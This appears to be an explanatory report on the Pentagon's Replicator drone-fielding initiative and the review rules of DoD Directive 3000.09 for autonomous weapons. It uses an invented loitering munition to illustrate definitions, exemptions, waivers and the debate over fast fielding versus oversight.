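# The Replicator Initiative: Fast Fielding of Autonomous Drones and the Pentagon's Weapons Review Rules

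## What Replicator was and how it was meant to work

Replicator was an effort by the US Department of Defense (commonly called the Pentagon, and since September 2025 also calling itself the Department of War) to equip American forces with thousands of cheap autonomous drones, boats and other uncrewed machines within two years. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks, the department's second-ranking official, announced it on 28 August 2023. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology quickly, coordinated the work, and the armed services bought systems largely through existing programs. Fielding a system means making it available for operational use, rather than for tests, exercises or experiments. By the deadline of August 2025, the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative*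 (2026), which relies on a former defense official's count.

Hicks wanted Replicator to deliver more than drones. In *Is Replicator Replicable?*, a September 2025 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, Richard Haley and colleagues write that the name reflects two aims, to multiply what a force can do in the field and to do so through a buying process that the Pentagon could repeat for other urgent needs.

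### The announcement and its reasons

Hicks spoke at a Washington conference of the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group. Her goal was to field autonomous systems in "multiple thousands, in multiple domains" within 18 to 24 months, according to The War Zone's *Replicator Is DoD's Big Play To Build Thousands Of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). In military usage, a domain is a setting for operations, such as air, land, sea or space. She did not name any models or prices.

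Hicks named China as the adversary and said its biggest advantage was mass: "more ships, more missiles, more people." The United States would counter with its own mass of machines that were "small, smart, cheap, and many," rather than try to match China ship for ship. She said these machines would be harder for an enemy to plan for and harder to hit. She expected them to work beside the large, expensive platforms that American forces rely on, such as aircraft carriers, not replace them. The purpose was deterrence. The War Zone pointed out that the two-year deadline would put the new systems in place around the time many forecasters thought China might move against Taiwan.

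Ukraine supplied the evidence that such a plan could work. "We've seen in Ukraine what low-cost, attritable systems can do," Hicks said, according to The Cipher Brief's *DoD's Replicator Drone Concept Builds on Lessons Learned in Ukraine*. *Replicator*, an analysis from Georgetown University's CSET, reports that Ukraine was losing up to 10,000 drones a month and its forces still got results in combat from the ones that remained. No air force could lose crewed aircraft at anything close to that rate and keep fighting. How far the lesson applies to the Pacific is less certain, because distances there are far greater than along a land front. The Congressional Research Service lists the chosen systems' range and tolerance of bad weather among the open issues for Congress.

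Hicks also promised in the August speech that the systems would keep working when communications were weak or cut off, and that the Pentagon would develop and field them in line with its "responsible and ethical approach" to AI. These promises conflict somewhat for an armed drone, because a drone that has lost its link to an operator must either act on its own software or hold back. Replicator did not replace the Pentagon's existing rule for such cases, DoD Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems.

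### "Attritable" and the cost-exchange argument

Hicks called the systems "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders accept a higher risk of losing them. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Innovation Official Discusses Progress on Replicator* defines the word in nearly the same way. Some attritable systems are used only once, such as loitering munitions, which can circle an area before diving on a target and exploding. Others, such as scout drones, may fly many missions, though their owners expect to lose some of them. In a second speech on 6 September 2023, quoted in Mobility Engineering Technology's *DoD Replicator Low Cost Autonomy Initiative is Not a New Program*, Hicks contrasted ships and aircraft that serve for 30 to 50 years with these systems, which the military might use for three to five.

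Some in the military disliked the term "attritable." The War Zone noted that the Air Force had begun to say "affordable mass" instead, because "attritable" suggests that commanders are more willing to lose aircraft than they might be. The dispute continued after the program's deadline. *Addressing and Amending “Attritability” of Unmanned Vehicular Systems* (2026), an essay in Small Wars Journal, argues that the current definition is inaccurate enough to distort military planning, and that cost alone makes a poor strategy. The criticism has some merit, since "cheap enough to lose" doesn't specify a price, and a commander's willingness to lose a drone depends on how many are left and how soon the factory can send more.

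The drones' low price was meant to create what the Congressional Research Service describes as an unfavorable cost-exchange ratio for the adversary, who would have to use a countermeasure, such as an interceptor missile, that costs much more than the drone it destroys. Suppose, using hypothetical prices, that an attacker sends 100 drones at $50,000 each, for a total of $5 million, and the defender fires one $1 million missile at each drone. Even if every missile hits, the defender has spent $100 million, 20 times as much as the attacker, and has 100 fewer missiles to use against the ships and aircraft that follow. If the defender holds fire instead, the drones can still carry out their missions, as CSET points out.

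But the result depends on the defender's cheapest effective countermeasure. If a burst of gunfire or a small interceptor drone can stop each drone for $5,000, defending against the same attack costs $500,000, a tenth of what the attacker spent. The cost argument for attritable systems therefore holds only while drones stay cheaper than the means of stopping them. Dispersal is a separate benefit that depends less on the exchange ratio. A force that spreads its sensors and weapons over thousands of machines loses little when one goes down, and it gives the enemy no single target worth a concentrated strike.

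### From a military need to a contract

*Move Fast and Scale*, a history by Hicks and Sherman published in June 2026, gives the fullest account of how the program ran. Aaron Sherman was Hicks's speechwriter, and both have a stake in Replicator's reputation, so their judgments of the program need more caution than their description of the procedure.

Replicator grew out of efforts to fix what the Pentagon calls the "valley of death", the gap between prototype and production where promising designs stall for lack of money and a buyer. Hicks had spent two years trying to remove the causes one by one. In June 2023 her adviser Joy Shanaberger proposed a narrower plan, which was to field one capability quickly and use it as an example to change habits elsewhere. Hicks chose uncrewed systems because she believed the services had neglected them for decades. She had watched the Navy turn a planned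 carrier-based strike drone into a refueling tanker. A small team then checked whether the existing budget and the one before Congress already included enough nearly ready designs. The team's check, only a first estimate of what was technically feasible, led to the formula of multiple thousands of systems in multiple domains.

The team told few people about the plan before the August speech so that no office could delay or weaken it. Hicks therefore publicly committed the Pentagon to a number and a date before anyone had selected the systems, an approach she compared to the moonshot. The bureaucracy could not quietly drop a public deadline, and the Pentagon had to choose systems that could meet it.

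Replicator had no program office or budget line of its own. In the September speech, Hicks said that "Replicator is not a new program of record" and that it would use existing money and legal authorities, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023). The Deputy's Innovation Steering Group, which Hicks co-chaired with Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, directed the initiative. The group included the service chiefs and secretaries and the regional commanders, and it met quarterly. Between meetings, DIU's director, Doug Beck, chaired a monthly working group that worked to resolve obstacles. Hicks called DIU the "engine room". The services kept control of their own purchases, partly because Senate appropriators had made clear in July 2023 that they distrusted new ventures run from the Secretary's office.

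Selection started from the needs of Indo-Pacific Command, the headquarters for US forces across the region that includes China and Taiwan. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU)'s *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative* (2023) describes the process. Officials first worked with the command to identify missions that attritable systems could perform. The services then surveyed what they already had in development or production and nominated systems that suited those missions. Finally, the team scored the nominees against a set of criteria and chose which to accelerate. For needs that no existing system met, DIU invited companies to compete through a "commercial solutions opening", a fast-track process that leads to a prototype contract. One competition for uncrewed boats, which opened in January 2024, drew more than 100 applications.

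Meanwhile, other staff studied how many units manufacturers could produce and at what price, which existing contracts the services could use, and where the budget fell short. Hicks approved the first group of systems shortly before Christmas 2023, less than four months after her speech. Hicks and Sherman write that going from stating a need to choosing a system normally takes one to two years.

Hicks said Replicator saved so much time because offices did in parallel what they usually do in turn. Ordinarily a regional command, then the Joint Staff, then a military service would each confirm a requirement and send a memo to the next office, losing weeks at each step. Under Replicator, their representatives settled the requirement on one secure call. Hicks denied that this was "concurrency", the practice of building a weapon before its design is finished, which has a bad reputation in the Pentagon.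 By her description, the time savings came from paperwork and did not require cutting tests.

The description is fair, but it covers only the months before production. Hicks and Sherman also include the testing and evaluation community among the many offices that could each block a program but could not push one through alone. They grant that such checks may be vital, and their remedy was to have leaders work together until every office had what it needed to agree. In their favorite precedent, the crash program of the 2000s to buy mine-resistant trucks for Iraq and Afghanistan, the Pentagon went further by producing, testing and fielding the vehicles at the same time. Congressional auditors judged the approach a success, but they stressed that the trucks used only proven technology, whereas software that lets drones coordinate with one another was not proven in 2023.

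### The systems and the two tranches

The Pentagon chose systems in two batches, or tranches, and kept much of both secret. It announced part of the first tranche in May 2024, in U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Hicks Announces First Tranche of Replicator Capabilities* (2024). The tranche covered uncrewed boats, aerial drones and defenses against drones, but the release named only one product, the Switchblade 600. AeroVironment's *AV's Switchblade 600 Selected for Tranche 1* (2024) describes it as a loitering munition that a soldier can carry, with an anti-armor warhead. The United States had already supplied Switchblade drones to Ukraine.

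The Pentagon announced the second tranche in November 2024, naming more systems. According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Announces Additional Replicator All-Domain Attritable Autonomous* (2024), the Army would get two small drones, Anduril Industries' Ghost-X and Performance Drone Works' C-100, which an infantry company can use to scout, keep watch and locate targets. The Marine Corps would get Anduril's Altius-600, a loitering munition for strikes beyond the operator's line of sight. The Air Force contributed its Enterprise Test Vehicle, a modular aircraft for testing components and ways of delivering weapons. Four firms were still building prototypes of it nine months before the deadline. The tranche also included classified systems, such as low-cost weapons for long-range strikes.

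The public list also includes Anduril's Dive-LD, an uncrewed undersea vehicle, although the Congressional Research Service treats its selection as reported rather than confirmed. The service says Pentagon officials confirmed the Switchblade 600, Altius-600, Ghost-X and C-100. Two of these four are weapons and two are scouts. The list is therefore a poor guide to how much of Replicator was armed, especially since the long-range strike systems stayed classified.

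A force with several thousand drones cannot assign a pilot and a radio channel to each one, so DIU ran two competitions for software to help control them. In November 2024 it gave prototype contracts to seven companies. One competition, Autonomous Collaborative Teaming, sought tools to automate coordination among hundreds or thousands of drones. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that it attracted 165 proposals, from which DIU picked those of Anduril, L3Harris Technologies and Swarm Aero. Contracts from the other, Opportunistic, Resilient & Innovative Expeditionary Network Topology, went to Aalyria, Higher Ground, IoT/AI and Viasat to make the command links to the drones more resilient, according to DefenseScoop.

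DIU awarded these prototype contracts nine months before the deadline. A drone such as the Switchblade 600 could go to troops without the new software, and the Pentagon had begun deliveries to units in May 2024. Swarming, in which drones coordinate among themselves to carry out a mission, was further off. In January 2026, the Congressional Research Service still judged that it would probably require more progress in AI, communications or both.

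Across the two tranches, the Pentagon considered more than 500 companies and gave contracts to over 30, three-quarters of them from outside the traditional defense industry. Hicks and Beck saw this as a result in itself, because they hoped steady orders would build up an American drone industry that Chinese manufacturers had crowded out of the commercial market.

### The money

When Hicks presented the Pentagon's budget in March 2024, she put Replicator's cost at $1 billion, split evenly between fiscal years 2024 and 2025. The Pentagon's slides showed no separate funding line for the program, and the department's comptroller, Michael McCord, said the location of the 2025 money was classified (Robertson, 2024, *Pentagon says $1 billion planned for first two years of Replicator*).

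The Congressional Research Service gives three components:

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Request to reprogram fiscal 2023 funds | $300 million |
| Fiscal 2024 appropriations | $200 million |
| Request for fiscal 2025 | $500 million |

In a reprogramming request, the Pentagon asks the defense committees of Congress for permission to spend money on something other than its original purpose. The table adds up to $1 billion, but the $300 million and the $200 million were probably not separate sums, though the 2024 total is about $500 million either way. Hicks and Sherman recount that Senate appropriators canceled the funding in the accounts the Pentagon had offered in its reprogramming request and approved the same money again in the 2024 appropriations act. Congress then acknowledged only "more than $200,000,000" for Replicator, a figure deliberately lower than the real one. The Pentagon's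 May 2024 release is consistent with this account, attributing about $300 million to the 2024 act and the rest of that year's $500 million to other existing sources.

The 2025 half of the funding was harder to secure because Congress passed no regular defense appropriation for that year and largely froze spending at earlier levels. A separate budget law in July 2025 included $500 million for attritable autonomous systems, which Hicks and Sherman interpret as Replicator's missing share. If they are right, the money arrived less than two months before the deadline. Hicks had also changed the funding terms for the second tranche, so that a service had to pay for any system it wanted included, except the coordination software.

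### Replicator 2

The Pentagon had always planned to apply the method to a second problem, and once it did, it called the original effort Replicator 1. On 27 September 2024, Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin signed *Replicator 2 Direction and Execution*, a one-page memo that set the new task of protecting the most important bases and troop concentrations against small drones. The cost-exchange argument helps explain the choice, because it applies equally to an enemy who sends cheap drones at American forces. Austin again gave DIU the lead and left development and purchasing mostly to the services. Replicator 1's two years had begun with a speech, before the money was in hand, but Austin expected Replicator 2 to improve protection within 24 months of Congress approving the funds. His successor, Pete Hegseth, moved Replicator 2's resources to a new counter-drone task force in August 2025, and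 the task force announced its first Replicator 2 purchase the following January.

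## The rule for reviewing autonomous weapons, step by step

Replicator's armed systems came under DoD Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Hicks approved this version in January 2023, seven months before she announced the program, and it stayed in force throughout Replicator's two years. The White House did not order a revision until June 2026, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

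The directive sets general requirements, such as realistic testing and legal review, for every weapon with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. A smaller class of autonomous weapons must also pass a senior review, in which three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Weapons exempt from the senior review must still meet all the general requirements.

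To illustrate the rules, suppose a company sells an invented loitering munition called the Plover, which has a camera and software that recognizes armored vehicles. In "confirm" mode, an operator watches the video and picks a vehicle, and the Plover homes in on it even if the radio link fails. In "search" mode, the operator draws a box on a map, and the Plover attacks any tank of a certain model that it finds inside the box.

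### Autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon system is one that can "select and engage targets" on its own once activated. The Plover in search mode fits this definition. It would still fit if the operator could watch the video and call off the dive, because it would attack if the operator did nothing. The directive calls such a weapon an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, meaning that its design lets an operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

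A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to attack only the individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has chosen. The Plover in confirm mode is semi-autonomous. Software in such a weapon may find and track possible targets, rank the chosen ones, time the shot and steer the weapon to impact, so long as the operator decides what it attacks. The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on after launch, if crews fire them in a way that makes it likely the seeker will find only the chosen targets.

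The definitions don't depend on whether a weapon uses AI or how well it flies itself, as Gregory Allen pointed out in CSIS's 2022 paper *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The Israeli Harpy, a decades-old drone, qualifies as autonomous with conventional software. It circles an area for up to nine hours, waits for signals that match its library of enemy radars, and attacks the source. A missile that used machine learning only to plan its flight path would not qualify. Software that recommends targets to a commander would not qualify either. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn do not count it as a weapon system in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*.

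Horowitz and Kahn also argue that autonomy is a matter of degree, but the Pentagon still has to decide whether each weapon needs the senior review. For an attack drone, the decision often depends on the phrase "specific target group," which the directive defines as a discrete group of potential targets, such as a particular formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. A type of target does not count, even one as narrow as a single model of tank. If an operator sends ten Plovers against the tank company parked in a certain orchard, the operator has selected a group, and the drones can attack its members without becoming autonomous weapons. If the operator instead sends them against any tank of that model inside the box, the operator has selected only a type, and the software chooses the targets.

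Paul Scharre's line-by-line commentary, *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), calls this definition the most significant clarification in the 2023 text. Scharre led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes one of the hard cases the definition still leaves. A brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that scouts found 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive. If the swarm then hunts for them one by one, it is unclear whether an operator selected those targets. The directive sets no time or distance limit that would settle this. In practice, a Plover that cannot tell one tank from another of the same model would be attacking a type of target.

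Another difficulty is that a weapon can fit both definitions, because the directive defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous weapons by what someone intends them to do. Suppose the Plover's software can run search mode, but the Army trains its crews to use only confirm mode. Such a weapon fits both, and its intended use decides whether it needs the senior review, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if none of their modes is intended to be autonomous. Just Security notes that doctrine and policy alone keep some weapons capable of autonomy in the semi-autonomous category, so the classification of Replicator's munitions depends partly on how the services planned to use them. A regional commander may not later turn on search mode at will, because the directive requires the senior officials' approval before commanders use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that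 takes it outside its exemption.

### What lies outside the directive

The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, however autonomous they are. If the company replaced the Plover's warhead with a second camera, the directive would not cover it, even if the Army bought thousands. This is the most important exclusion for Replicator, because its public list included scouts as well as weapons. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided missiles. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive binds only the Pentagon, not the Central Intelligence Agency, which has been actively involved in using armed drones.

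Arming a scout drone brings it under the directive. Critics have complained that early armed drones escaped proper review because the military first deployed them unarmed, for surveillance. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that the 2023 rules on modified systems may address that complaint. Kahn (2023) explains in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* that adding autonomous functions to a weapon can trigger the senior review, even if the original has been in service for years. A scout Plover given a warhead and a search mode would therefore need the same approval as a new weapon.

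### The flow chart and the four exemptions

The directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a proposed new or modified weapon needs the senior review. A weapon does not need the review if an earlier senior approval covers it or if it falls under one of four exemptions.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, so a Plover sold with only confirm mode would not need it. A Plover would need the review if the Army meant to use search mode as well, even if crews expected to use that mode only rarely.

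The directive also exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people on them, or crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles, against sudden or massed attacks. These weapons may select only materiel (equipment, not people) as targets. The standard example is the Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun in service since 1980. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that an operator normally controls it directly but can switch it to automatic when there are more incoming threats than a person can track. The Navy has recently used it in the Red Sea to protect ships from Houthi missiles.

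A separate exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by attacking only materiel. Scharre noticed that this exemption doesn't require the attacks being defended against to be sudden or massed. Search-mode Plovers might qualify if the Navy put them on an uncrewed boat to destroy whatever threatened it, with an operator watching. Plovers that flew inland to look for tanks could hardly count as defending the boat.

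The remaining exemption is for autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, as some forms of electronic attack do. The Army's search-mode Plover fits none of the four exemptions. It selects its own targets, attacks with a warhead, and defends neither a base nor a vehicle, so the Army must submit it for senior review.

The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must ensure that the Pentagon's buying rules require offices to document each exemption from the review, before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre writes that under the 2012 version, nothing in the buying process required anyone to consider whether a weapon needed the review. The 2023 text also created an Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group, which advises on doubtful cases if a service asks. The service doesn't have to ask, and nobody has to publish the exemption record.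 The service that wants to buy the Plover therefore makes the first judgment on whether it is exempt.

### The two reviews

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them before fielding. All three officials at each review must approve the weapon before it can proceed. The working group, whose members include lawyers, testers and AI staff, supports the officials but does not make the decision. Horowitz, who directed the office responsible for the 2023 update, said the group's job was to "put the paper package together," according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023).

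The officials must verify the following points:

| Matter | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows it in the planned use | Demonstrations show that operators and commanders can exercise it |
| Limits of time and area | The weapon attacks within them, or else stops or seeks operator input | Not listed separately |
| Risk to people and things that are not targets | The design and planned use account for it | Not listed separately |
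| Failures and tampering | The design minimizes them | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for new causes of failure |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Training and controls | Not listed separately | Training is adequate, and operators can readily understand the controls |
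| AI | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's AI principles | The planned use is consistent with those principles |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

Before development, reviewers look mostly at designs and plans. The Army would have to show that a search-mode Plover breaks off when it reaches the edge of its box or runs out of time. Before fielding, reviewers look mostly at evidence, so the Army would need results from realistic trials, perhaps with decoys, jamming and civilian trucks among the tanks.

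Experts disagree on how hard the reviews are. Horowitz calls them "a simple checklist" that draws on rules every weapon must already meet. Allen, writing for CSIS about the 2012 version, counted 11 requirements, each requiring considerable evidence, and thought the best proof of their rigor was that no Pentagon organization had even tried to meet them. The 2023 version lists 14. Horowitz is right that most of the criteria are ordinary, but meeting them still takes time when three very senior officials must each be satisfied. The lack of attempts is weaker evidence than Allen suggests, because offices may have had no weapon that needed the review, or may have wrongly believed that the directive banned such weapons. Either way, a program on a tight schedule had a reason to leave out search mode.

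### When the reviews fall due

For the largest programs, formal development begins at Milestone B, the decision to start engineering a weapon for production. For others, it begins after the preliminary design review that ends the technology maturation phase. Research and early prototypes come before either point, so the Army could build and fly a search-mode Plover without senior approval. Horowitz lists the belief that such work needs senior approval among the myths that slow the Pentagon down. He overstates this a little when he writes that nothing in the directive regulates prototyping and experiments. Experimenters can postpone the senior review, but the directive's scope expressly includes the design and testing of armed systems.

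The Army might instead buy the Plover as a finished product. The directive requires both reviews for a weapon that the Pentagon will develop and then field. If the company has already developed the Plover with its own money, the Pentagon has no development phase to approve, and by implication only the fielding review remains. The Plover would then skip the review that explicitly checks limits on time and area and risks to bystanders. The Army would still have to address those limits in testing, and its lawyers would still have to consider the law of war, but the directive would no longer require three senior officials to verify the limits or the risks to bystanders separately.

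A weapon counts as fielded once a unit has it available for operational use, however the Pentagon bought it, so even a prototype qualifies if it is ready for combat. A battalion that keeps 200 search-mode Plovers in its stores for a crisis has fielded them, even if nobody ever launches one, but not if it only flies them in an exercise and returns them to the company. It is less clear whether a unit in the Pacific has fielded drones that it officially holds for exercises but would use if war broke out. Drones delivered only for experiments would not count as fielded systems in a tally of Replicator's results.

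### Duties that apply to every armed system

Suppose the Army gives up search mode and buys the Plover for confirm mode only. The Plover no longer needs the senior review, but the directive's testing section still applies "regardless of the acquisition pathway," so a fast contract does not exempt it from testing. Scharre notes that this clause was new in 2023 and covers even purchases in which the Secretary of Defense's office would normally have no role.

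The Army must test the Plover's hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and must look for unanticipated behavior. The tests must include cyberattacks and, if the weapon uses AI, must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. Under the directive's design rules, the relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology and data sources, and a trained operator must be able to readily understand the controls. Lawyers must review the purchase, or any later modification, for consistency with domestic and international law. The Army must also certify that operators have the training to exercise judgment over the use of force.

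After a weapon's initial operational test, the service must check that later changes, including software updates, have not degraded critical safety features. If an update lets the Plover look for its chosen tank again after losing it behind trees, the software has a new operating state. Testers may have to establish how the drone behaves in that state, including whether it might lock on to the wrong vehicle. A larger change may require a new operational test of the whole system. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office oversees realistic testing of major weapons independently of the program offices, directs how much retesting takes place.

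A weapon that has passed the senior review must also go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, targets, environment or expected countermeasures change substantially. Allen had warned in 2022 that requiring senior approval every time a machine learning model was retrained could create an insurmountable barrier. The word "substantially" in the 2023 text avoids that result, but outsiders can't tell from the directive how large a change must be to require new reviews.

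The directive requires broad testing but sets no numerical standards, such as a minimum number of test flights or a maximum rate of attacks on the wrong target. Instead, it has the under secretary for research and engineering oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. DOT&E approves test plans only for major programs and others it has designated for oversight, so a service that buys a few hundred cheap Plovers may plan, run and judge the tests itself.

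### The urgent-need waiver

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Any of the four officials involved in the two reviews can request a waiver. Scharre calls the provision an "escape clause" from the approval process, and Human Rights Watch considers it one of the directive's significant loopholes.

The waiver lifts Section 4, which contains the reviews and their criteria, and Paragraph 1.2.c, which makes the reviews compulsory. It does not lift the testing duties in Section 3, the requirement to train operators, the design rules on human judgment, or the services' duty to conduct a legal review. With a waiver, the Army could send search-mode Plovers to troops without the senior approvals, but it would still have to test the Plovers and have lawyers review them. Officials outside the Army would not check whether the tests and the legal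 review were adequate.

The directive does not define "urgent military need" or set an expiry date for waivers. It also does not require anyone to review the weapon afterward or inform Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), Congress required notice of waivers in its fiscal 2026 defense law, which came after Replicator's deadline.

Replicator's own leaders held some of these powers. Hicks, as Deputy Secretary, could grant a waiver to a program that she had launched and publicly given a deadline. Grady, who co-chaired the program's steering group, could request a waiver, and as vice chairman he also took part in both reviews. People with an interest in meeting the deadline could therefore decide whether a weapon skipped the review, though this overlap is not evidence that they misused their powers.

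### Human judgment and the "human in the loop"

The directive does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve each attack, and the phrase does not appear in it. Many people believe that it does, including some senior officers. Allen's article for CSIS cites Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on the Pentagon's defenses against drones and said in 2021 that policy required a human "within the decision cycle" to authorize an engagement. Two months later General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, described a similar limit for lethal force against people as "well within our current policies." The directive even expressly exempts from the senior review some defensive weapons of the kind Pelini's office worked on.

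The rule requires that a weapon's design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The Congressional Research Service explains that people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but need not control it manually. Horowitz gives the example of a future air-to-air missile used where communications have failed. A commander authorizes the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then finds its own target and cannot be recalled. In his view, the people involved exercised their judgment before and at launch. By the same reasoning, an officer who draws the Plover's search box could exercise the required judgment by establishing what else is likely to be inside it.

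The exemptions may explain some of the confusion. An attack drone with a warhead can normally avoid the senior review only if an operator selects its targets. Operators do select the targets for most such weapons, so it is easy to mistake this condition for a universal rule. Kahn says that some Pentagon leaders wrongly treated the review as a barrier to autonomous weapons, and that Human Rights Watch wrongly called the 2012 version a moratorium on them.

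The more serious criticism, from Human Rights Watch, is that neither version of the directive states what level of judgment is "appropriate" or who determines it. The group favors "meaningful human control" and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The American government answered in a 2018 paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, that the right level differs by weapon and setting. That is a good reason not to write one fixed rule for a ship's gun and a tank-hunting drone, but it also makes the standard hard to enforce, because an outsider has little basis for showing that a particular weapon fails it. Three officials must at least reach a view on the question in the senior review, though the directive doesn't require them to do so for exempt weapons.

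### What changed from 2012

Horowitz told reporters in January 2023 that the update was "not a major policy change," Breaking Defense reported. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) already contained the same basic definitions, the phrase about human judgment and the two senior reviews. The 2023 version added definitions of specific target groups, fielding and formal development. It kept the limits on time and added limits on area, a check on risks to non-targets, and the Pentagon's AI principles. It also widened the exemptions to cover weapons located away from the base they protect and weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles.

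The 2023 policy weakened some of the 2012 wording. Testing and training previously had to "ensure" that weapons work as expected, but now they must provide "sufficient confidence," a change that Scharre and Human Rights Watch both noticed. The practical difference may be small, because the opening of the testing section still uses "ensure." The 2012 waiver provision named the requesting officials jointly and expressly barred the Deputy Secretary from waiving the legal review. The 2023 version lets one official request a waiver and drops that bar, although the services still have a separate duty to conduct a legal review.

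The 2012 version required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to make sure that a weapon would not select new targets on its own after losing communications. The 2023 version drops this rule, which matters particularly for drones that must work under jamming. A Plover meant to switch to search mode whenever jamming cut its link would still need the senior review, because the Army would be planning to use it autonomously. But the 2023 exemption depends on how the Army intends to use the weapon, and the rule no longer requires engineers to build that limit into it.

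## Three views on whether fast fielding and weapons review can coexist

Any weapon that Replicator fielded had to meet the directive's requirements within the program's two years. In *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) predicted that the program would speed up hard decisions about which AI was mature and trustworthy enough to deploy, including in weapons. People disagreed from the start about whether faster decisions could still be careful.

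Hicks and her colleagues believed the Pentagon could field drones quickly and still review them, provided that reviewers joined the work early. Human rights groups and other critics feared that a rushed program would satisfy the rules on paper but escape real scrutiny. Acquisition reformers worried more about the Pentagon's normal process, which they expected to deliver the drones too late to matter.

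### Coexistence and "responsible speed"

The case for coexistence rests on the idea that safety is part of what makes a weapon useful. "Safety is critical because unsafe systems are ineffective systems," Hicks said in November 2023, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy* (2023). Horowitz developed the argument two months later in CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), an interview with Allen. He said that a weapon that behaves unpredictably doesn't work, and that nobody has a stronger interest in working weapons than the Pentagon. In his account, the senior review was meant to let commanders trust the weapons they receive. On this reasoning, skipping the checks saves no real time, because commanders would be afraid to launch the drones.

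Supporters also thought that the 2023 directive had removed a source of delay. Hicks called the policy "clear and well-established" that September, according to The Hill's *Pentagon’s new AI drone initiative seeks ‘game-changing shift’ to global defense* (2023). Horowitz recalled that outsiders had previously suspected the Pentagon of building "killer robots in the basement," while some insiders were confused about what the directive allowed. In Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*, Scharre said that the 2012 version required a review without explaining whom to ask or how to begin. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told the same outlet that the longer rule might look daunting but gave project managers a "green light" because they could now see which criteria they had to satisfy. Managers who know the criteria at the outset can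 design for them, which makes it less likely that a reviewer will reject the finished weapon.

At a DIU conference in California, Aditi Kumar, a deputy director of DIU, explained how Replicator would put this into practice. According to DefenseScoop's *DIU consults Pentagon policy shop to move Replicator technology at ‘responsible speed’*, she said that DIU and Indo-Pacific Command refined the plan for using the drones while they were still choosing them. If the plan assumed a degree of autonomy that a drone did not yet have, developers would start to build it. If that brought the drone under the directive, DIU would call in the Pentagon's policy office to speed up the review and help build "the right checks." Meanwhile, the research and engineering directorate would put the systems into exercises already on its calendar. The results would go back to the command, which would revise its plan,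 and back to the policy office if necessary.

Suppose the command's plan assumed that the invented Plovers would hunt for tanks under jamming. If each office waited its turn, the policy office might first learn of search mode when the Army submitted a complete design. Kumar's method would save time by avoiding such late surprises, because the policy office would learn of search mode while the plan was still a draft. The Army could then rewrite the plan so that confirm mode was enough, or start collecting the evidence that the senior review requires.

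Kumar said Replicator had eased DIU staff's fear of getting into trouble, but she also said "we will be wrong" and that some capabilities would fail. Martin Lindsey, the science and technology adviser at Indo-Pacific Command, told the same conference that Replicator might lead the Pentagon to revise what it was "good with" in its rules of engagement. Supporters can see this as healthy learning, while critics may wonder whether a program built for speed should help rewrite the limits on its own weapons.

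In a November 2023 session transcribed by the Defense Writers Group (2023), a reporter told Hicks that Replicator seemed to be "about circumventing that process," meaning the usual competition for a major program. Hicks replied that Congress had already authorized other routes, including a faster path for mid-sized efforts and a separate one for software. She said her staff looked for promising programs that had run into a barrier, which she and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs could then order removed. They would leave healthy programs alone. Her examples of barriers were manufacturing, software design and the requirements process, and did not include testing or weapons review.

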